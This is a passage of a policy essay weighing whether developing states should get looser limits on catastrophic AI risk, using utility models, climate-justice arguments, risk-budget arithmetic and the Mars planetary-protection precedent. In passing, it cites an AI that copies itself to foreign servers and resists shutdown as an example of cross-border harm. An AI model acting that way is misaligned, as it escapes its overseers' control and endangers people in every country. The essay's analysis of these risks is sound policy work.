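Nigeria's government was one of the three that came closest to asking for differentiated responsibilities, among those that Jahangir and Hendrix quote. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering a statement for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but listed its possible benefits for healthcare, education and agriculture. A government that thinks this way might well accept a higher chance of catastrophe than a European one would. Shettima did not, however, name a level of risk that Nigeria would accept or ask for a rule that would bind other countries more tightly.

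President Javier Milei of Argentina went further against regulation, promising not to regulate AI pre-emptively, to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents, and to offer tax incentives. But he objects to any government limiting what people can create, in the United States as much as in Argentina, so he has no need for a principle that distinguishes between rich and poor states.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the right of each nation to develop its own models in line with its own goals and priorities. Nine months earlier, India had defended CBDR at the WSIS review. Together, the two positions provide much of the case for a differentiated limit, under which developing countries would have a right to build models and lighter duties when they do. India did not combine them in either statement, and they do not necessarily lead to such a limit, since a country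 can have the right to build its own airliners and still have to meet the same safety standards as Boeing.

Pakistan and Türkiye asked for something else. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", a concern about who controls access to the technology. *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (Geo News, 2026) reports that he also called for human control over AI. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye wanted a UN convention that would give all countries a common legal framework.

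None of these governments, coalitions or researchers asks for developing countries to be allowed a higher probability of catastrophe. Somebody may have done so elsewhere, but on this evidence, the strongest version of differentiated responsibilities is a philosophical possibility that nobody has yet adopted as a negotiating position.

No binding limit on frontier AI exists yet for a state to seek an exemption from, and for most poor countries in 2026, money and chips are worth more than permission for projects they cannot carry out. If governments start to negotiate a numerical limit, a developing state close to building a frontier model will have a reason to ask for a different one. Developing countries secured their exemption from the Kyoto Protocol's targets while governments were writing the targets.

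## The case for letting poorer states accept more risk

A government that wanted a looser limit on AI risk for poor countries could argue for it in four steps:

1. The risk that people should accept depends on what they stand to gain.
2. AI's benefits are worth more to poor people than to rich people.
3. A looser limit would bring those benefits to poor countries.
4. A state may make this choice for its people.

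If all of this is true, a poor state should have a higher risk tolerance than a rich one, meaning it would accept a higher probability of catastrophe for the same benefit. A uniform ceiling would then make the poor state give up a risk worth taking. The argument leaves out the danger to people in other states, but its weakest part is the assumption that poor countries need riskier projects to get the benefits.

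### Risk in proportion to benefit

Patients accept side effects from a cancer drug that they wouldn't accept from a headache pill. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to heart surgery. A patient who would otherwise die within months may sensibly agree to an operation that could kill them today. Any risk limit above zero accepts some danger in return for a benefit, so if benefits didn't matter, the only defensible limit would be zero.

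A simple calculation shows why a poor person might accept more risk than a rich one. Suppose the value of life at a yearly income of c dollars is the natural logarithm of c/500, and the value of death is zero. Each doubling of income then adds the same value, about 0.69.

Life on $2,000 has a value of ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose an AI project would double that income to $4,000, raising the value to ln 8, or 2.08, but would kill the person with probability p. The gamble's expected value is 2.08 × (1 − p), because death has a value of zero. The person should accept if this is at least 1.39, so p can be at most 1 − 1.39/2.08, or 33%. For a person on $50,000, doubling income would raise the value of life from ln 100 (4.61) to ln 200 (5.30), so the maximum is 13%.

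Nobody should read 33% as a proposal for a risk limit. The two people in the example care only about their own income and survival, and the results change a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk on $2,000 | Highest acceptable risk on $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income doubles, as above | 33% | 13% |
| Income rises by 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Income rises by $1,000 | 23% | 0.4% |
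| Life has zero value at $250 instead of $500 | 25% | 12% |
| Life has zero value at $1,000 instead of $500 | 50% | 15% |
| Extra income loses its value faster (value of life is 1 − 500/c) | 14% | 0.5% |
| Income doubles, but both lives start with a value of 4.61 | 13% | 13% |

The poor person accepts more risk in every row except the last, and that exception shows the source of the original gap. Doubling an income adds 0.69 to the value of either life, so both people gain the same amount. The poor person accepts a 33% risk only because the formula assigns a lower value to the life they could lose.

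AI's benefits are worth more to the poor than to the rich when they come as a fixed amount rather than a percentage of income. An extra $1,000 adds 0.41 to the value of the poor person's life and 0.02 to the rich person's. Medical advice for a district without a doctor is probably closer to a fixed amount.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Jones (2023) built a fuller version of this calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. As people get richer, they have more to lose and each further gain matters less, so at some point they should stop using AI.

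To find when people should stop using the AI, Jones compares the value of a year of life with a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. In his model, people should use the AI until this ratio equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, they should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

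If the value of consumption is logarithmic, reaching the stopping ratio takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. But if the annual risk is 2%, the stopping ratio is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should not use the AI at all. Jones describes both annual risks as "completely made up", so the result's sensitivity to the annual risk matters more than the specific numbers.

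The results also depend on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists express this as a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2 and an annual risk of 1%, Americans should use the AI for only 4.5 years, gaining 57% in consumption for a 4% chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

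Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. The logarithmic version of his formula gives a rough idea of how much more. In a country with one-fiftieth of American consumption, it makes a year of life worth about 2.1 years of consumption. At an annual extinction risk of 2%, the formula implies that Americans should stop using AI immediately, while this country should continue for 29 years and accept a 44% chance of extinction.

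When Jones fits the formula to American data with a coefficient of 2, however, it implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death. Many people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living. The model may be useful for Americans, but a poor country can't use it to decide how much risk to take.

In a second model, Jones considers a one-time risk when people adopt the AI, after which consumption grows by 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 35% when the coefficient is close to 1, but only 4.9% at 2 and 1.9% at 3. If the AI also halves the death rate, the last two figures rise to 29% and 26.5%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. This helps the argument for poor countries, where better medicine could prevent many early deaths.

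If AI brings unlimited consumption but does not extend lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as Jones gives future generations more weight, because so many future lives are at stake. The acceptable risk would then be the same for rich and poor countries. If AI also extends lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, since future people would live longer too. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse.

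### Later work on growth and timing

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case where the danger increases as AI enlarges the economy. The result again depends on risk aversion. If the coefficient is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast the economy grows. At 1 or below, the planner should tolerate much more, and faster growth matters more. Jones notes that a large economic literature focuses on coefficients above 1, which favours caution.

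Bostrom reaches much higher numbers by counting years of life instead of consumption. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

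A benefit as large as the one Bostrom assumes does little to support different risk limits for different countries. On his assumptions, a person with 30 years left to live should accept a risk of about 98%, almost the same as a person with 40 years left. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the figures would be 40% for the person with 30 years left and 33% for the person with 40. Rich and poor countries would therefore disagree more about acceptable risk if the benefit were moderate.

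In Bostrom's more detailed models, people can wait while AI becomes safer. He argues that poor, old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average. He adds that the best launch date is even earlier on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

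But Bostrom is choosing one launch date for the whole world. Giving extra weight to poor people's interests would loosen the limit for every state, including the United States, so it does not by itself justify having two limits. He also considers only people who already exist and says that no particular policy follows from his analysis alone. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

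### Does the calculation value poor lives less?

In the worked example, the poor person's life has a value of 1.39 and the rich person's 4.61. Anyone who thinks lives matter equally has good reason to object.

One defence of the formula is that its numbers describe a person's own choice. Someone with very little may take a gamble that a richer person would refuse, and an observer can predict this without believing that the poor person matters less. This is a fair defence of the formula as psychology, but it fails once a government or treaty body uses the same numbers to set a limit, because that body is then treating a poor person's death as a smaller loss.

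A better answer is to give both lives the same starting value. The last row of the table does this for a doubling of income, and the difference in acceptable risk disappears. For an extra $1,000, though, the poor person should still accept a risk of about 8% and the rich person 0.4%. The case for a looser limit can therefore hold despite the complaint if it relies on the size of the benefit rather than the claim that poor people have less to lose.

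Another reason for caution is that a country might accept a dangerous AI project only because it is poor. If someone takes a dangerous job only because nothing else will feed their family, the obvious way to help is to offer them a safer job. The same applies to the country, provided that somebody actually offers it a safer alternative.

### Necessities, luxuries and the right to development

The philosopher Henry Shue made a similar argument about climate change without any formula. In a 1993 article he separated subsistence emissions, which people produce to meet vital needs, from luxury emissions, which they could do without. The Prindle Institute quotes his view that it is unfair to ask some people to "surrender necessities so that other people can retain luxuries". His distinction suggests that an AI risk taken to provide a district's first medical advice is better justified than one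 taken to improve online advertising, though a uniform ceiling would treat both the same.

Shue (1994), in *After You*, expected rich people to offset any growth in poor people's emissions, but a looser AI limit would come with no such offset. He also noted that clean energy would largely remove the conflict between escaping poverty and protecting the climate, since people need the energy and not the carbon dioxide. A later paper, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, argues that now that clean energy can be as affordable as fossil fuel, the useful distinction is between subsistence energy and luxury energy. Similarly, a rural clinic needs good medical advice, and the risk of a frontier training run is necessary only if no safer model can provide that advice.

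Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* gives an example of how identical rules can be unfair. Three parties have $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, and each must contribute a third to a common project. The poorest is left with $600 in a place where survival costs $750. Shue concludes that those with more should normally contribute more, and defends a guaranteed minimum for everyone. A uniform AI risk limit that kept a country in deep poverty would be unfair for the same reason, unless richer states made up the loss, in which case the country would not need a looser limit.

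A poor state could also cite the right to development, which the UN General Assembly set out in its 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. The declaration is not legally binding, and only the United States voted against it. It entitles all people to take part in development and enjoy its results, and gives states a right and a duty to make policies for it. A treaty that stopped a country from using AI to treat the sick would be hard to reconcile with this, although a right to development doesn't include a right to every means of achieving it.

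### Training riskier models or using existing ones

Poor countries may have a strong claim to AI's benefits, but the evidence suggests most would get more from using models than from training riskier ones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* distinguishes between adopting existing tools, adapting them to local languages and conditions, and building frontier models. The Bank expects the biggest benefits to come from adapting tools and considers building frontier models unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future.

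The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in developing economies, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, says developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. He is thinking of small, cheap tools that help a nurse make a diagnosis or a farmer choose when to plant.

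Poorer states face more basic obstacles to benefiting from AI than risk limits. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet access. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are offline and that low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. Permission to train more dangerous models would not give schools electricity or internet access. Few poor countries could even use that permission, since the 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

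Estimates from the International Monetary Fund are less encouraging. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) simulated ten years of AI's effects and found that it would raise world output by between 1.3% and nearly 4%, with a gain of between 1.9% and 5.6% for the United States. Advanced economies could gain twice as much as low-income countries, which have fewer jobs that AI can help with and are less prepared to use it. If access to AI were limited, the effect on American growth would be more than three times the effect in low-income countries. In *AI and the global productivity divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues also expect that poorer countries may gain less, partly because they have fewer knowledge-intensive services.

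The argument is much weaker if poorer people's incomes rise by a smaller percentage than richer people's. In the worked example, a 5.6% rise in income justifies a risk of at most 1.2% for the person on $50,000. For the person on $2,000, a rise of half that percentage would justify a risk of at most 2.0%, and a rise of a third would justify at most 1.3%, which leaves little reason for different limits.

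The IMF figures are from April 2025 and may be much too low. In June 2026 the World Bank published scenarios in which, on optimistic assumptions, the 2030s would be the strongest decade for global growth since the 1970s, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*. But larger total gains would not by themselves justify a looser limit. A government should compare the riskier model with the best model the limit allows, because its people could have that one without the extra danger. Suppose the best allowed model would raise the poor person's income from $2,000 to $3,600, and the riskier model would raise it to $4,000. The highest acceptable extra risk then falls from 33% to 5%.

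Defenders of a looser limit can reply that a country using only foreign models depends on the companies that supply them. The World Bank shares this concern. A supplier could raise its prices, ignore a small language or withdraw the service under pressure from its own government. These are good reasons for a country to want models it controls. But it could get them by adapting an open-weight model or training a smaller one, and a limit on catastrophic risk would normally permit both.

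They might also say that only a frontier model could make the discoveries that poor countries need most, such as better treatments for neglected tropical diseases. This is a stronger reply, because companies have little reason to spend computing power on patients who cannot pay. If such a discovery required a riskier model, a limit would do serious harm. But patients would benefit from a new drug wherever the model ran, so the argument supports an exception based on a project's purpose, whichever state hosts it. Rich states could also pay laboratories that already have frontier models to work on these diseases.

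### Who gains and who consents

Even if a looser limit raised a country's average income, its people might not share the gain. The World Bank warns that AI could increase inequality within countries, and Cerutti and colleagues leave this out of their model. Suppose that ten people each live on $2,000 and an AI project doubles their total income, but one person gets all the extra money. If we add up the ten lives with the formula used earlier, the highest acceptable risk falls from 33% to 15%. The nine who gain nothing should not accept any risk.

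How the gains were divided would depend on who owned the project and how the state taxed it. A ministry that used a model to run free clinics would have a much better claim to take risks for its people than a company that exported its services and kept the profits abroad. The 1986 declaration supports this distinction because it says development policies should aim at the well-being of the whole population and a fair distribution of the benefits. A treaty that gave every developing state the same looser limit would ignore the distinction.

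Governments often take risks on behalf of people who haven't individually agreed to them, such as when they build dams above towns or license nuclear power stations. No state could function if every resident had a veto, so it would be unreasonable to demand unanimous consent for an AI project. But people who live below a proposed dam can at least learn about it, campaign against it and perhaps move away. Nobody can move away from an AI catastrophe, and if it killed everyone, there would be no voters to remove the government afterwards.

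Approval by a president who controls the courts and the press is weak evidence that the population accepts the risk. Approval by a parliament that had seen an independent estimate of the danger and a binding plan for sharing the gains could be much stronger evidence. The declaration also calls for people's free and meaningful participation in development, which would be difficult if the developer kept its safety tests secret.

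Children would still have no vote, though they are a large part of the population in many poor countries. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that younger people should usually prefer to wait, because they are more likely to be alive when safer AI arrives. A parent might accept the risk because a child needs a doctor now, or refuse it because the child could lose sixty years of life. A government can't tell from average income which choice its people would make, so if it relied on that figure it would be assuming their consent.

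## Why one state's looser limit endangers every state

The indivisibility objection to differentiated limits is that some harms fall on everyone, whoever caused them. A treaty with a looser limit for one state therefore lets that state impose the extra risk on all the others, including poor countries that get none of the benefit. Even a parliament that had seen every safety test could accept a risky AI project only on behalf of its own people. If the project caused a pandemic, people would also die in countries whose parliaments had never discussed it.

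The objection does not assume that poor states are careless. It would apply just as well to a looser limit for Switzerland.

### Which harms are indivisible

The clearest cases of harm that crosses borders are an engineered virus and a model that copies itself to foreign servers and resists shutdown. The World Internet Conference's proposal goes further and says that rules in a single country struggle to contain AI's risks, yet "no nation can remain unaffected".

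Many everyday harms from AI stay within the state whose looser limits allow them. If a bank in Brazil uses biased software to decide who gets a loan, or a Brazilian hospital uses a faulty diagnostic tool, the people harmed are Brazilians. A poor state can reasonably set its own standards for such systems, much as the Rio Declaration lets environmental standards suit local conditions.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. The same experts cite European Union figures for the year to June 2024, when 322 of 11,079 recorded incidents, about 3%, affected several member states. But an AI-driven attack on software that hospitals and banks everywhere use could spread much further, so a treaty would have to account for the kind of attack a model makes possible.

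The size of a harm is a poor guide to whether it will spread. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years, even with practical safety measures in place. Yet a recession could cost one country $100 billion and barely affect most others, while a leaked virus that killed 5,000 people in 60 countries would be a much smaller but indivisible harm. The objection therefore supports a common limit on harms that spread, but has little bearing on large losses confined to one country.

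### How separate risks add up

Suppose several AI projects are running in a given year, and project i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding one is 1 − pᵢ. If the projects fail independently of each other, the chance that all of them avoid catastrophe is the product of these terms, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

When the individual probabilities are small, the combined probability is very nearly their sum. Ten projects at 1 in 100,000 each give a total of 9.9996 in 100,000, or almost exactly 1 in 10,000.

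If the risk from one of the ten projects rises to 1 in 1,000, the total rises about elevenfold, to roughly 1 in 920. The other nine still contribute 9 in 100,000 between them, but the tenth contributes 100 in 100,000, which is 92% of the total. Over a century at that level, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10%, compared with 1% before.

The nine stricter states can do almost nothing about this by tightening their own limits further. Even if they shut down their projects, the total would fall by only 8%. Space scientists met the same problem when they tried to stop probes from carrying bacteria to other planets. *Planetary Contamination II*, a discussion of Soviet and American practice, points out that a country could greatly increase the cost and complexity of its missions without significantly reducing the chance of contamination. It compares the problem to radioactive fallout from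 atmospheric nuclear tests, because one nation's sensible policy depends on what the others do.

### When failures are correlated

Frontier projects probably do not fail independently. Their engineers read the same papers and train models in similar ways, so a flaw in one project may well exist in the others.

Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, use a thumbtack to explain why this matters. Three people each think that a dropped tack has an even chance of landing on its head. One has tossed it for months and treats every toss as independent, so she puts the chance of ten heads in a row at less than 1 in 1,000. Another knows that the tack always lands the same way but not which way, and puts the chance at one half. The last has no idea how biased the tack is and puts it at about 9%. Their estimates for ten tosses differ by up to a factor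 of 500, even though they agree about a single toss.

The tosses stood for bacteria on Mars. A thousand bacteria are not a thousand separate chances, because they all die if the planet is too hostile for life from Earth and may all thrive if it is hospitable. AI could be similar. A popular method of keeping models under control might work for every model below a certain strength and for none above it. If ten projects rely on that method and it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, either all ten fail or none do, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 rather than the roughly 1 in 10,000 it would be if the projects failed independently.

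In general, the total probability is at least that of the riskiest project and at most the sum for all of them. Correlation between failures moves the total towards the lower end, but it also makes loosening one limit worse in relative terms. If failures are fully correlated, the total equals the riskiest project's probability, so raising one project to 1 in 1,000 takes the total from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold increase.

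The formula also holds each probability fixed. If other states responded to one state's looser limit by cutting their own safety testing, or if firms moved to that state, the total would rise by more than calculated.

### What a government leaves out of its calculation

A government that counts only its own dead will accept far more risk than the world as a whole should, so the threat to its own people doesn't ensure that it will take only sensible risks.

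Suppose a state with 83 million people, about 1% of the world's population, is considering a project whose benefits would all go to that state and be worth as much as saving 8,300 lives. The project could also cause a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth. The state's expected loss is 83 million lives multiplied by the probability of catastrophe, so the state breaks even at a probability of 1 in 10,000. The world would lose 8.3 billion lives, so it breaks even at 1 in a million. The state would therefore tolerate a probability of catastrophe 100 times as high as the world would.

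The factor is the world's population divided by the state's, regardless of income. It is about 6 for China and India, about 24 for the United States and about 20,000 for Iceland, so the objection also applies to the leading states. On this reasoning, an American government has a stronger incentive than an Indian one to gamble with other people's lives. A treaty that loosened the limit for India while trusting the United States to look after the world's interests would misjudge their incentives.

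These factors are upper estimates for most governments. If half the benefit of an American project went to people abroad, the factor for the United States would fall to 12. If the government of the 1% state gave a foreign life a tenth of the weight of a domestic one, its factor would drop from 100 to about 9. A factor of 9 is still large, and a government under pressure from voters or rivals may give foreign lives even less weight.

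Developers sometimes also justify going ahead by saying that somebody else will do it anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, has given this kind of explanation for joining the race, and describes the racers as stuck in a collective action problem. The excuse fails under the formula for independent projects, because a new project with a risk of 1 in 100,000 adds about 1 in 100,000 to the total however many others are running, unless it replaces one of them. The excuse is better if all the projects share the same flaw, because a new project no riskier than the rest then adds no risk.

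One remedy is to give the people exposed to a risk some control over it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) imagines two groups, which could be states or companies, that would each endanger the public to pursue their own goals. A catastrophe would hurt both, so if they govern a system jointly, public safety has two advocates instead of one. Each member of a joint committee might have the power to start a shutdown. The groups could still take risks that they broadly agreed on, whereas a state acting alone under its own looser limit would not need anyone else's agreement.

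### Weakest links and total effort

Economists have studied a related question about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways in which separate contributions can combine. In the first, the contributions add up. In a weakest-link case, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. In a best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine that the whole world can use.

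The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to countries. His *Why cooperate?* (2007) describes weakest-link goods as those "that depend on the states that contribute the least". His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) classed cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as additive, because it makes no difference where they take place. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link task, because the disease survives if even one country fails to eliminate it. Barrett put defence against bioterrorism in the same class, because a pathogen released in any country would leave all the others vulnerable. Because a country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit from its own precautions and cannot rely on those of others, he expected governments to spend too little on prevention and more on measures such as stockpiling vaccines.

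AI risk fits more than one of these descriptions. Independent training accidents are additive, since each project adds its own probability to the total. Accidents from a shared flaw are closer to a weakest-link problem, because the riskiest project sets the total. Publishing the parameters of a model that could help someone make a bioweapon is strictly a weakest-link problem, because once one developer has done it, the others' restraint achieves nothing. Some defences, such as a better way to detect engineered viruses, are best-shot goods.

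Whether risks are additive or weakest-link determines whether one state can compensate for another's looser limit. With additive risks, the United States could offset a riskier project in a poor country by making its own projects safer, but in a weakest-link case it could not. One state's looser limit is dangerous in both cases if the difference is large, but other states can offset a smaller difference only if the risks are additive.

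Hirshleifer argued that people tend to contribute closer to the right amount in weakest-link cases than in additive ones, because anyone who shirks lowers the total for themselves as well. He thought this might explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. But the incentive depends on what each party wants. A state that is content with a 1 in 1,000 risk has no reason to reduce it further, and the other states are exposed to that risk too.

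Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran laboratory experiments in which people had to contribute enough to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty was especially harmful in the weakest-link version, where nobody could make up for one person's low contribution. Governments do not know at what point an AI model becomes dangerous, so they would face this harder version, with an uncertain threshold.

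States solved a weakest-link problem when they eradicated smallpox. Every country had the same target of zero cases. The poor countries where the disease persisted paid about two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders, and received roughly $98 million in international assistance. According to estimates that Barrett cites, eradication was worth about $350 million a year to industrial countries alone. The programme would have failed if a few poor countries had been given a looser target, and helping them meet the common one repaid rich countries many times over.

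### Sharing out a risk budget

Defenders of differentiated limits can reasonably reply that the probability of a catastrophe can be divided among countries even if the harm can't. A farmer in Peru has reason to care about the total probability, but little reason to care how much of it each country contributes. Governments could therefore agree on a risk budget, a total probability for the whole world, and divide it unequally, as they might a carbon budget.

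Suppose the budget is 1 in 10,000 a year and there are ten projects. With equal shares, each may run a risk of 1 in 100,000. Governments could instead limit six projects in leading states to 0.5 in 100,000 each and four projects elsewhere to 1.75 in 100,000 each. The six would use 3 in 100,000 and the four would use 7 in 100,000, for the same total of 1 in 10,000. The limit for the four is three and a half times as loose, but as long as the risks are additive, nobody abroad is in more danger than under equal shares.

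The argument for such a split is practical as well as moral. Leading companies have more testers and better security, so they can probably reduce their risk by a given amount at lower cost. Asking them to reduce it more is like cutting emissions where it is cheapest to do so. Engineers already think this way about single systems. *CENTRY* (2026) divides the acceptable risk from one AI system between its datasets, hardware and models, and notes that unused risk budget in one part can offset an excess in another.

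But a risk budget can justify only a limit that is a few times looser, not the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 in the original example. If the six leading projects stopped altogether, the other four could have 2.5 in 100,000 each. The poor state that wanted a training run with a 1 in 1,000 risk would need ten times the whole world's allowance for a year.

The offset also weakens as failures become more correlated. If all ten projects fail together or the riskiest fails first, the total risk is 1 in 100,000 with equal shares and 1.75 in 100,000 with unequal shares. Both are well within the budget, but the unequal division raises everyone's risk by 75%, and extra care in the leading states would not lower it.

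### A precedent on Mars

Space agencies once tried something very similar. By 1969 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, had agreed to limit the chance of contaminating a planet such as Mars during the first decades of exploration to 1 in 1,000. According to *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, different nations were then to have fractions of this probability. Tennen (2002), in *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*, adds that each nation divided its fraction among its own missions.

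Hall's *Planetary Quarantine* describes how NASA started from COSPAR's estimate of how many flights could contaminate a planet and gave each mission a share of the permitted contamination risk. NASA allowed Mariner Mars 4 a risk of 4.5 in 100,000, and each of the two Viking launches 1 in 10,000. The shares depended on the type of mission, and the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers. A reliable guidance system could often keep an orbiter within its share, whereas a lander needed expensive sterilisation.

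So dividing a probability among states is not absurd, and the shares need not be equal. But the stakes were much lower for Mars than they are for frontier AI. Contaminating Mars would have ruined a chance to look for life there, but it would not have killed anybody on Earth. Very few nations could send probes, and COSPAR's requirements were not legally binding.

### Who should get the larger shares?

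Climate negotiators have argued for decades about how to divide emissions, and the same arguments would come up over a risk budget. Suppose three states divide a budget of 10 in 100,000. State A has 350 million people and an average income of $80,000, and accounts for 80% of the computing power that AI projects have used so far. State B has 1.4 billion people and an average income of $14,000, and accounts for 18%. State C has 250 million people and an average income of $2,000, and accounts for the remaining 2%. States A and B loosely resemble the United States and China.

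| Allocation rule | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per person | 1.75 | 7.00 | 1.25 |
| In proportion to past computing power | 8.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| In inverse proportion to past computing power | 0.22 | 0.98 | 8.80 |
| By need (population divided by income) | 0.19 | 4.36 | 5.45 |

*Each figure is a yearly probability of catastrophe in 100,000.*

Equal shares per person are less fair than they sound, because they give most of the budget to State B, which is richer, has more people and already builds frontier models. A small poor country would get almost nothing, however badly it needed the benefits.

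A state's past contribution to risk can be used to justify either a tighter or a looser limit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes giving companies free allowances for the computing power they use to run their models, scaled to their existing use. It argues that OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, should not get the same number as a newer, smaller company such as Harvey AI. The proposal aims to make AI more efficient and does not deal with catastrophe. If applied to a risk budget, the same rule would reward the states that have already taken the most risk with larger shares.

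If past contribution counts as a debt, the result reverses and State C gets nearly nine-tenths of the budget. Such a debt is harder to establish for AI than for carbon. Under this rule, the state with the least experience of controlling the danger also gets the largest share of it.

Allocating by need fits the moral argument for looser limits best, but it gives State B more than 40% of the budget regardless of whether any project would help the poor. A more careful version would give shares to particular projects, such as a model for tropical medicine, and would require judging how likely each was to deliver its intended benefits.

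Whichever rule governments chose, a share would be useful only to a state that could show it was staying within it.

### Can anyone measure 1 in 100,000?

Aviation regulators work with numbers this small. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts to one in about 114,000 years of flying. That is close to the 1 in 100,000 a year in the example. But engineers can test an engine until it breaks, and airlines fly enough hours to reveal a bad design. When the framework appeared, no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind.

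An accident-free record would be almost useless as proof that a project meets its risk limit. If a project runs for n years without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that its yearly risk is below about 3/n. Confirming that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 years, or 30,000 years with ten identical projects. Distinguishing a project with a risk of 0.5 in 100,000 from one with a risk of 1.75 in 100,000 would take even longer.

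That leaves expert judgement, and experts' current estimates of the risk are far above any budget of this size. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. A budget of 1 in 10,000 a year allows about 0.05% over five years, so the estimate is some 430 times the budget. Part of the gap comes from the broad definition of catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues stress that the figures describe beliefs rather than measured frequencies. But they also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Spread evenly, that is about 4 in 10,000 a year, four times the budget, even though extinction is a much narrower outcome. A government that believed either estimate would conclude that the budget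 was already exceeded and that no risk was left to allocate to anyone.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, say there is no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, beyond general agreement that it is above zero. They argue that the precautionary principle nevertheless gives states a legal duty to reduce the danger. On this view, a state can know that it must act but cannot calculate its fair share of the total risk, because nobody can estimate that total.

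COSPAR eventually abandoned the Mars budget because of this kind of uncertainty. The calculation depended on the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars. According to *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, estimates of that chance varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. Harrison and North questioned whether even very sophisticated people could directly judge probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000, and suggested breaking the problem into parts that experts could assess separately. In 1984 COSPAR dropped the overall probability as its central concept and adopted categories based on a mission's type and destination. A 1992 review by the US National Research Council called it "difficult, if not impossible" to estimate the potential for contaminating Mars.

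Governments could do the same for AI with capability thresholds, which need no probabilities, but thresholds only sort models into categories, and categories cannot be added up to give a total risk. If a poor state may build a model with some dangerous ability and the leading states may not, nobody can work out how much safer the leading states must become to compensate. The whole defence of unequal shares is that the total risk stays the same, and a state cannot show this without numbers.

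Dividing a total amount of computing power would be easier to check, but it would not reliably keep the risk constant. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run's risk equals the square of its computing power. Two runs of 2 units each would create 8 units of risk, while a run of 1 unit and a run of 3 units would create 10 with the same total computing power. An unequal division would then be more dangerous than an equal one, even if every state stayed within its allowance.

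### New projects and a total that nobody agreed to

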